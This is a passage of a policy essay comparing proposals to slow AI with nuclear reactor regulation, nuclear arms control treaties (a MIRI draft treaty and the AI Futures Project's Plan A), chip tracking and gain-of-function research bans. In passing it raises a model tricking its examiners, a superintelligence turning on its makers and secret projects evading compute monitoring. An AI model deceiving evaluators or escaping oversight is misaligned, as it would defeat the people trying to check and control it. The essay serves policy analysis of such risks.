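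The correction weakens the comparison with AI. The commission was much better at discouraging new plants than at stopping those already under way, and the Three Mile Island accident happened at one of the latter. An AI agency might similarly deter new companies while the leading laboratories, which already have the data centers and staff, carried on. The accident did no detectable harm to anyone's health, so Alexander could say that it wasn't "major". But a regulator that usually errs toward caution can still approve one bad reactor, and a single mistake with superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

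Alexander saw some of these limits. He wrote that a regulator would not help much if a model could trick its examiners, or if it was dangerous even inside a test. He also didn't want AI to stop forever, because although he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that within a century people would be dead or their societies in steep decline. One reader objected that he had given very little evidence for the decline. By Alexander's own estimates, though, an agency as obstructive as San Francisco's housing officials would be dangerous if it lasted for generations. He needs one that is slow for a while and then approves safe systems, and the history he cites gives little reason to expect the approvals.

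### How a bad regulator could fail to slow AI

A badly run drug agency delays drugs because every drug company needs its approval. AI differs in several ways, and critics of regulation have cited these differences to argue that bad rules could fail to slow dangerous AI work or even speed it up.

Governments may exempt themselves from AI rules. Maxwell Tabarrok expects officials to restrict private AI while racing to build it for their armed forces, just as they held back civilian nuclear reactors but built thousands of bombs. Europe's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. One reader replied that a lack of regulation doesn't stop governments from building military AI either, and that stopping them will take a law. This is true, but the law would have to restrict governments themselves, which an agency that makes companies fill out forms would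 not do.

Rules may also hinder safety researchers more than large AI companies. A reader of "The Regulatory Option" pointed out that DeepMind could easily pay for compliance, while Yudkowsky's much smaller Machine Intelligence Research Institute might find its safety research illegal. An exemption for safety research might not help if courts read it narrowly. Someone else thought such a ban unlikely because regulators usually act where a product could harm consumers, and the institute sells nothing.

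In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn imagines a small group asking an AI agency for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The agency refuses without explanation, though it approves huge training runs for leading laboratories and military contractors. The contractors have dealt with the government for years, and the forms suit their kind of request.

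AI work may move to countries with looser rules. In another of 1a3orn's stories, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film, and researchers leave for India and Australia. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but more countries are building it and they care less about safety. "The Regulatory Option" counts a delay of a few years as a success. How much such a delay would help would depend on what safety researchers learned in that time. In the story, they learn almost nothing useful because they can study only weak systems.

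Companies might stay and evade the rules instead. A reader of 1a3orn's post pointed to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, which predicts that companies will present dangerous new models as small updates of old ones to avoid another review. It compares this to how Boeing presented the 737 MAX, a redesigned airliner later involved in two crashes, as close to the older 737.

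Regulatory capture could lead the agency to help the biggest companies. 1a3orn imagines a license requirement that eliminates powerful open-weight models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few firms. Those firms' profits double, and they spend the money on more AI. One reader of "The Regulatory Option" saw an advantage in this, since a few companies could agree to slow down more easily than many could. But richer companies could also race faster, and a license gives them no reason to slow down instead.

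Ngo complained that supporters of AI rules had written almost nothing about how capture might increase the danger. The commenter Orpheus16 said nearly everyone he talked to in AI policy had thought about it. Kokotajlo said he had often brought capture up and thought he had even called it the most likely outcome. He said it had made him question whether his own work was helping. He wants particular rules that companies would find hard to bend, not more AI regulation in general. One such rule would require companies to tell the public what their unreleased systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. He likes a plain pause partly because it is harder to corrupt than a complicated system of tests.

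Rules about trivial concerns take up somebody's time, though "The Regulatory Option" treats the delay they cause as having no downside. In 1a3orn's first story, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to drop the subject and fix the model's trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because the agency won't approve it otherwise. The regulation takes up some of the company's time, most of it the safety team's. Officials could easily write such a rule. Tabarrok recalls that when Sam Altman testified in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

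These objections don't show that markets would do better. A reader called cousin_it asked why anyone who thinks governments are too shortsighted to handle existential risk would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies do look ahead, just as a retiring farmer protects his soil because ruining it would lower the farm's sale price. But that price reflects damage to the farm's own soil, not to a neighbor's well, and most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. The critics do show that clumsy regulation can miss its target in both directions, so it delays AI less reliably than the history of drugs and housing suggests.

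### What AI rules have slowed so far

By late 2026 several governments had AI laws, so people no longer had to argue only from the regulation of drugs and nuclear reactors. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, Alexander estimated the cost of the milder American laws. Besides disclosure, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest companies to protect whistleblowers and to test for abilities that could cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, and he estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, a thousand times as much.

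People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from delay, staff and complexity, and suggested multiplying the estimate by ten, which brought it to 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates wanted next, which would require outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander meant this to reassure people who fear losing a race with China, but it is discouraging news for anyone who hopes that rules will buy time. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If a company's budget stays the same and training becomes more expensive, then

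delay = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(new cost ÷ old cost)

| Rise in the cost of training | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 4 to 7 months |
| 900% | 1 to 2 years |

To delay a company by even a year through cost alone, rules would have to make training at least three times as expensive.

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that this kind of calculation leaves out the main effect of compliance, which is to slow the whole organization. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department holds the business back by much more than that. He also expects rules to grow over time, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks, and expects talented young engineers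 to avoid companies full of paperwork.

Alexander replied that he had already multiplied by ten for friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan answered that friction limits a company's speed and isn't a tax. If he is right, the delay grows with the length of the project. When every step takes 10 percent longer, ten years of progress take eleven. Neither measured how fast a laboratory worked before and after a law. The factor of ten comes from conversations with employees, and Facebook's lawyers presumably also prevent some expensive mistakes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

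Alexander thinks other AI laws slow the use of AI but not progress toward superintelligence. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination and offer people an appeal. These requirements might lead a small clinic to give up on AI, but they would hardly affect a laboratory training the next frontier model.

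Europe's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also burden small firms more than large ones. The European Commission estimates that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A firm that sells €200,000 worth of hiring software a year would spend about 12 to 20 percent of those sales on compliance, while a company that spends billions on a training run could pay that amount many times over without changing its plans.

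So far the bureaucracy in Brussels has mostly delayed its own rules. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies to write the technical standards that companies would follow. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the law too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. When companies may go ahead until an agency has finished its rules, a slow agency gives them more time to operate without those rules, whereas "The Regulatory Option" assumes that a slow agency makes them wait.

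The clearest government delays to American frontier models came from direct interventions in June 2026, when it banned Claude Fable 5 for 18 days and limited GPT-5.6. These measures held up customers but did not stop the companies from training their next models. Anthropic chose a longer delay on November 30, when it postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive said he might extend the delay in January. Fear of another ban may have influenced the company, but paperwork and licensing did not cause the delay.

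American export controls on AI chips probably slowed frontier development more than any of these. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if the controls worked perfectly, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if American companies could sell China their advanced chips. He converts the difference between a tenfold and a twofold advantage into 8 to 17 months. These controls slow AI in one country, not everywhere. They also work in nearly the opposite way from the law that "The Regulatory Option" called for, since they cover a few products from a few companies and officials know exactly what they are trying to stop.

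The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Kokotajlo initially guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AI that matches human abilities would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Supporters of vague rules can't choose when the delay comes. Years of paperwork might slow today's useful products without providing any extra time when AI nears human abilities.

### Hoping for a law's side effects

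People often support a law for reasons that its text doesn't mention. A doctor may back a cigarette tax to reduce smoking while the treasury wants the money, and this isn't deceptive if the doctor says so. Alexander was similarly open when he told readers that an AI regulator might be worth having because it would be overcautious.

"The Regulatory Option" goes further by proposing to offer politicians a law about AI's effects on jobs and bias, though its author thinks worrying about those is a joke compared with worrying about extinction. He jokes that the ideal bill would forbid companies both to discriminate against nonbinary gender identities and to promote them. A senator who voted for such a law to protect workers would not know that its sponsors hoped it would work badly. Critics of zoning rightly complain about the same tactic when opponents of new apartments sue over an environmental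 review to keep their parking.

Misleading senators about the law's purpose makes the plan less likely to work, though someone who expects extinction might think the deception is acceptable. Legislators judge a law by its stated purpose, so if companies complain that a jobs law is slow and confusing, legislators have good reason to simplify it. The sponsors couldn't defend the delay without admitting that they had wanted it all along. An agency with a mandate to protect jobs would also have no grounds for stopping a superintelligence if the company building it promised to keep its workers.

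The deception would also hurt the credibility of other supporters of AI rules. When Alexander says that disclosure laws add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, his opponents have to believe that he isn't secretly hoping for 50 percent. That is harder to believe when they can already read "The Regulatory Option" on a public forum.

The author chose indirect means partly because an open ban looked politically hopeless in 2022. Since then, Yudkowsky has publicly called for a treaty to stop AI from advancing, and the Plan A group has published a detailed proposal to slow it down. Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training when it announced its six-week delay. People who want delay can now ask for it directly and name the systems they want to stop.

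## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

The two most detailed proposals for delaying AI are for agreements between the United States and China. Both are modeled mainly on nuclear arms control, which limits bombs, and much less on the rules that made reactors expensive to build.

### How nonproliferation works

Nonproliferation uses agreements and inspections to try to stop the spread of a weapon or its ingredients. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, but making either material takes large plants and specialized equipment, so governments concentrate on controlling those.

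The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It lets the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them, provided they don't help anyone else get one. The other members promise not to build bombs and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A country that cheats may face sanctions, and sometimes sabotage or air strikes.

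In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves part of the credit, though Kennedy's number was a guess. American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build bombs.

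India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, hid plutonium from the inspectors, withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not make it stop. Governments tried to keep Iran from building a bomb through sanctions, computer sabotage, and a 2015 deal that the United States left three years later. In June 2025, Israel and the United States launched air strikes.

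Four countries outside the original five nuclear powers now have nuclear weapons, which is a good result compared with Kennedy's forecast. A similar result for superintelligence would be terrible if a single system could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept this and say that an AI agreement can't allow even one failure.

### Why supporters compare AI to bombs

Reactor regulators approve a useful machine once its owner has made it safe enough. That process doesn't suit people who believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They want nobody anywhere to build this one technology, and Yudkowsky's rule is that treaties should deal with dangers to people on the other side of the planet.

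Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are scarce and hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a small city, so they are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because developers can't build frontier models without it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a limit on computing power that drew on the nuclear treaty and the chemical weapons ban.

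The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, whereas a ban on superintelligence would also bind the countries that lead in AI. For the United States and China, the closer precedents are the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and let each other's inspectors in.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train it:

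| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

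Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor their use. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

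The limit of 16 chips comes from how long they would take to train a model. Working at a realistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or two years

A data center with 100,000 of these chips would pass the upper limit in under three hours.

Better algorithms would undermine this arithmetic. If past trends continue, the computing needed to reach a given ability will fall by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²², and someone with 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Officials would interview AI researchers and track their jobs, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.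 Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the agreement. It could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But both members would have to agree to each of these inspections, so either could block one on its own soil. The draft relies on their intelligence agencies to make up for blocked inspections. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

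Scher and colleagues think governments could find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They don't estimate how likely the agreement is to collapse, but they do estimate the effect of a narrower one. If the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps two years to catch up.

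Someone can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still doubt that a treaty is the right response. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments have to adopt it now.

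### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tells a story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves realistically. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal at the most basic level.

In the story, both governments first declare their data centers and stop training new models while they negotiate. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records, and the owners move the chips to licensed data centers that both countries can audit. Training then resumes under the shared limit on capabilities. Companies must publish their research but may not release the finished models for download. In the mid-2030s, the two countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts to give people and AI systems several years to work out how to control smarter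 AI. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The group prefers this to a full stop, which it expects would collapse, plausibly within about a decade. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites as its main precedent the treaties on long-range missiles between Washington and Moscow, which collapsed after about thirty years.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects. The ten-year estimate also depends on slowing the improvement of algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would take less than four years to match what all of the chips could have done at the start. Plan A therefore steers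 companies toward improving their models with more chips rather than better algorithms.

That would also leave both countries with far more chips to race with than before if the deal broke down. To reduce this danger, China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could reach them. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. One critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if the reason is that Canada is easy to invade.

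Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Money is a smaller obstacle, since monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

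### Alexander's defense of the chip rules

Critics said that tracking the world's AI chips would create a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander responds by comparing chip tracking to the regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax. He argues that a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 despite the paperwork, and that chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them.

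His estimate that chipmaking would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden combines three guesses. His own was 40th to 75th, a chip expert's was 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was 60th to 97th. In all three, the burden would become heavy, but they differ on how heavy it is now.

Ordinary phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If people came to own about twice as much computing power as today, governments might have to tax consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI.

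Alexander concedes more about the ban on new open-weight models after 2030. The plan includes the ban because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a secret project could use one to speed up its own research. In exchange, companies would have to publish their methods so that rivals could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

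He also says that the Trump administration quietly adopted several stricter-sounding chip rules in January 2026. By his account, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, make sure those customers verify their own customers' identities, certify the security of the buildings that will house the chips, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. He adds that the rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they seem to be export conditions more than a general system for AI chips. They are a precedent for tracking chips, but a weak one for letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

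The comparison with medicines is a good answer to people who expect any factory inspection to lead to tyranny, but it is less useful for judging whether the rules would work. Chip inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing as well as where they went, whereas drug inspectors only have to track the pills. Society also survives the leakage of some controlled pills onto the street, and it may not tolerate similar leakage of chips as well.

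### Whether inspectors could tell what chips are doing

Reactor fuel is usually less than 5 percent enriched, and a bomb needs about 90 percent, so an IAEA inspector can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can run a chatbot, help design a drug or train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run a finished model but not train a new one. This would work only while running finished models is harmless. If those models could do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask them to do, which is harder and far more intrusive.

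Many of the necessary verification tools don't exist yet. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years. In 2026, the Institute for Progress was still recommending that somebody build a first fully verifiable data center. Harack (2025) explains in *Verification for International AI Governance* that weapons and other mobile devices that use AI would be harder to check because armies won't want foreigners examining them. These gaps are a good reason to fund the research now, whatever one thinks of the treaties.

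The two proposals differ most on algorithms. MIRI's draft would stop people from improving them, while Plan A would make companies publish the improvements. One reader of the Plan A announcement objected that researchers who share their work freely will probably discover and publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge to delay this. The plan's writers replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. Another reader noted that secrecy is risky too, because if only Washington and Beijing knew how to build a superintelligence with few chips, either could do it without the other finding out.

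### Why a country might cheat or refuse

Kokotajlo thinks countries have a better reason to limit AI than to limit nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them, but a superintelligence might turn on its makers, or help a president or company seize power at home. If leaders believed this, they would want to stop developing it for their own sake and would need less policing.

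Governments may not believe that an AI agreement is in their interest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies have to stay ahead of China in AI, and treats access to chips as the most important way to do it. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept parity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that China will feel desperate enough to sign, since it was only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, robots and electricity.

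According to the same critique, Plan A gives the two governments a way to cripple each other's economies but no procedure for settling disputes before they use it. In one scene the presidents simply bargain, threaten and yell. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Dangerous AI produces no such signal, so the governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current race, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one.

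Force is a weaker threat than MIRI's draft suggests. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other governments bombed them to stop their weapons programs. Bombing a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is believable mainly against smaller countries.

Monitoring would also affect ordinary users. Plan A would allow up to 100,000 H100s worldwide to run AI for consumers without recording their questions, and up to 100 billion to run it with records. At those limits, about a millionth of the computing would be fully private, in a world where people use AI for nearly everything. The author who replied said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. Supporters could therefore give up the parts that libertarians dislike most and keep the inspections of training.

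### Where the talks stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to anything close to either proposal. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Declarations and hotlines roughly correspond to the first two of six stages in MIRI's draft, which describes a possible path to a treaty and, eventually, a safe superintelligence.

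### Which comparison fits which policy

The history of nuclear reactors is a better guide than that of nuclear weapons to licensing each new AI model, or to requiring companies to keep making their products safer. Regulators would judge useful products one at a time, and they could delay them or keep changing the rules, as they did with nuclear plants. A ban on the very largest training runs is more like nuclear arms control, as long as those runs need thousands of scarce chips and superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters fear. American export controls resemble the West's Cold War restrictions on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, which were meant to keep the West ahead.

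Both proposals nevertheless include a good deal of reactor-style regulation. Under MIRI's draft, a university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from the inspectors of two rival governments. Anyone who distrusts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should expect that permission to come slowly. MIRI can accept this because it wants a long delay anyway. The usual complaint about regulators applies more to Plan A, which depends on officials in both countries continuing to approve better models, year after year, before the agreement collapses.

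## Gain-of-function research: the other exception

Many people who think the FDA is too cautious also want governments to ban some laboratory work on dangerous germs, such as experiments that make a virus more contagious. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some of them called for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with the virus to learn quickly whether a vaccine works.

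The argument from consent explains the difference, since researchers can isolate a volunteer until he recovers, but an altered virus that escaped could infect people on other continents who never agreed to the risk. If this justifies a ban, supporters of strict AI rules have more than one exception, and it is harder to accuse them of inventing a rule just for AI. The two dangers still differ, because a pandemic would probably leave survivors who could learn from it.

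The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain of function can mean any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Most such research is harmless. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could help a pathogen spread, cause worse disease or evade vaccines. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural mutations to watch for and to prepare vaccines early.

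### From two bird flu papers to a funding ban

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for the work. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. A federal advisory board asked journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and the journals published both papers in 2012. Meanwhile, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped their work. They resumed in early 2013.

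In October 2014, after unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH decided which projects this covered. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, and 7 of them later got exemptions.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, replaced the pause with a review framework in December 2017. A department panel would examine any project expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and the funding agency would then decide whether to fund it. No other department set up such a review.

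After Covid-19 appeared, critics asked why neither the pause nor the framework had stopped an NIH-funded project on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They said the project altered viruses in just the way the rules were meant to catch. Its defenders said, as the NIH had, that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible.

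The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. It dropped the term "gain of function" as too vague and required special reviews for more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that officials had earlier floated an even broader policy. Universities would identify risky projects, and funding agencies would decide on them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would learn so little about the experiments.

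The policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order requiring officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ended such funding in China and in countries with weak oversight. The NIH later suspended 40 projects.

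Officials took 441 days to write the replacement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or contagious, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which species it infects, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. The NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

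Under the 2026 policy, scientists and their universities must certify whether a project might fall under the ban. A single government board reviews the doubtful cases, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The board was due in October 2026, and the agencies' detailed guidance was due in November. In September, the NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended research as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

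### Estimating the risk of a laboratory pandemic

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, published the best-known estimate in the journal mBio in 2014. They started with official accident records from high-security American laboratories, which showed four infections of workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They then used models of how influenza spreads to estimate a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.

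chance per laboratory-year: 0.2% × 5% to 60% = about 0.01% to 0.1%

They estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The upper figure is based on a third of the world catching a virus that kills 60 percent of those infected. Multiplying the low estimates of probability and deaths gives 200 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work, and multiplying the high estimates gives 1.4 million.

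Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2011 bird flu teams, replied in the same journal in 2015. He objected that the accident records came from many kinds of laboratories and germs. His own staff wore better protective equipment, received flu vaccines and had antiviral drugs and quarantine rooms ready. He lowered the estimated risk for each precaution and concluded that an accident in his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

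Fouchier's objection to the records is reasonable, since the infections came mostly from bacteria that rarely spread between people. His final number is much harder to believe, because he multiplies the effects of several precautions as if they failed independently. A worker who hides a torn glove because he fears for his job may also skip the quarantine. In 2016, a government-commissioned study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of giving absolute figures, partly because data on human error in laboratories were so poor.

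History suggests that the risk from research in general is well above Fouchier's figure. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely matched strains from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. A House subcommittee's Republican majority concluded in 2024 that a research accident probably caused it, while the subcommittee's Democrats thought a natural origin was also plausible. Either outbreak could have happened without gain-of-function research, since an unaltered virus can escape too.

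The two published estimates of the yearly risk differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million, even though both sides could consult records of real accidents. People who estimate the risk from superintelligence have no such records, so they should expect at least as much disagreement.

### What the restrictions stop

Supporters of the ban also have to count the people it harms, including anyone who dies because it suspended an experiment that would have led to a vaccine.

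The American Society for Microbiology says the 2026 policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of prohibiting research that helps doctors detect and treat disease. The policy allows development of "essential medical products" and offers faster reviews in a declared emergency, but scientists do much of the useful work years before anyone declares one.

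The suspended projects support his complaint. About half of the 40 are on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a Science article (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the others study antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and don't use the viruses directly.

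Surveillance has suffered as well. In 2025 the NIH called a network that studies emerging diseases "unsafe" and ended it. Congress made the agency revive the network for at least a year, but SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the network's scientists may no longer look for new viruses in wildlife. A researcher could catch an unknown virus while collecting it. But collecting viruses is a different activity from making a known virus more contagious, and a ban on enhancing viruses doesn't justify a ban on collecting them.

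Claims that the research leads to vaccines are weaker. The GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the riskiest experiments had taught scientists how pathogens spread and cause disease. It found a broad consensus that these experiments could be dangerous, but none on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The auditors had little evidence to draw on, since seven of the eleven relevant journal sources they found were commentaries. Critics of the experiments say that computer models and safer methods could answer many of the same questions.

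The penalties give scientists the same incentive to be overly cautious that critics see in drug reviewers. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, but there is no such penalty for dropping a useful experiment. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds.

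Lipsitch's doubts are more credible because he wanted tighter rules and had cautiously supported Trump's 2025 order. In July 2026 he told Reardon that the new policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry it out.

### A ban on organisms that nobody can make

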